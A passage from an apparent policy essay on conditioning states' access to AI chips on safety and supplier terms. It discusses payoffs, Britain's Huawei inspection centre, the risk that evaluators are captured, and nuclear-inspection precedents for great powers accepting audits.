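The state is better off accepting the safety half of the offer than staying out, and slightly better off again if it also accepts the supplier half, so it accepts both. This gets the club the supplier condition, which it could not get by insisting on it.

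The result is different for a state that needs chips badly and would suffer a lot from losing its Chinese suppliers. If access is worth 16 and the loss from dropping those suppliers is 9, mixed terms are worth 5.5 and the state accepts them. With the offer split, the supplier half is worth 8 − 9 − 0.75 = −1.75, so the state takes only the safety half and keeps Huawei. By separating the conditions, a club therefore gives up leverage over the states that mixed terms hurt most. It may accept this if it wants those states to report accidents honestly.

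A second objection is that inspectors cannot clear every supplier, and Britain's experience with Huawei supports it. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, staffed by Huawei and overseen by British officials, examined the company's equipment. By 2019 the overseers could give only limited assurance, partly because they could not confirm that the networks were running the same software the centre had inspected. They found poor engineering but did not blame the Chinese state for it. In July 2020 Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions made the company's future supply of chips harder to assess.

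Some equipment will fail a safety condition because inspectors cannot verify its software. Regulators can state that reason openly and apply the same rule to every supplier with this problem. Limiting a ban on this equipment to sensitive uses would also save money. European operators warn that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment could cost €40 billion, about four times what the Commission has acknowledged (Udinmwen (2026), in *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*).

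Capture of the neutral body is harder to prevent. Whoever pays an evaluator or supplies its staff will have influence over it. Even EU members, who share courts and a parliament, disagree about who should define supply-chain risks, and Spain has insisted that national governments play a part (Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). Drawing panels by lot and letting other institutes repeat the tests would limit the damage one captured institute could do. These measures would help little if most institutes depended on the same government for money or chips.

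The great powers may also refuse to bind themselves. The United States rejects outside review of its security measures at the WTO, and China has been no more willing to accept foreign inspectors. But both have accepted limited nuclear inspections. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to international inspectors, after countries such as West Germany complained that the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden only their industries. The agreement took effect in 1980, and China made a similar one later that decade. These agreements were mostly symbolic, since both excluded military sites and the inspectors have visited few American plants, but they made it easier to ask other countries to accept inspection. The United States could do something similar by putting one American-owned data centre through the same audit as the one in Fortaleza and publishing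 the result.
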